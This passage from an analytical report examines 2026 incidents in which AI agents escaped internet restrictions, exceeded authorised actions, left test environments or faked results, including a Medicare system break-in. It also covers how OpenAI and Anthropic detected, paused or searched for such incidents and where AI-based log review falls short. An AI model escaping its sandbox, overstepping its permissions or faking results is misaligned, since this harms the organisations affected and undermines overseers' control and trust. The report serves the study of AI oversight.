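The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The September event is probably the escape that staff took about two and a half hours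 to stop. If so, the shutdown was slow, but the news reached people who could halt the company's main work.

Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Giving up a release is expensive, so it is better evidence than a promise in a policy. However, OpenAI made both decisions after two months of public criticism, so they may not show what it would do without public scrutiny.

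By then OpenAI also had its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which makes pausing the default. In June, the test continued because nobody on call saw a reason to stop it.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. But detailed timelines exist mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic, and they come largely from the companies themselves. ITPro noted that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour a week before the Medicare news. Developers that search hard will also report more incidents, so a developer that has disclosed none may have better controls or may not have looked.

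After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 records to about 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, though even a search this large could have missed something.

That is reassuring, but both searches relied on AI to judge the records. Both could have missed an incident that the AI misread or that left none of the expected signs. Having people read a sample of the unflagged records would help only a little. If they read 3,000 at random and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but about 470,000 records could still contain incidents.

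The organisation under attack may notice what the developer misses, as Hugging Face did. But Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only 12 weeks later, when its staff opened OpenAI's email.
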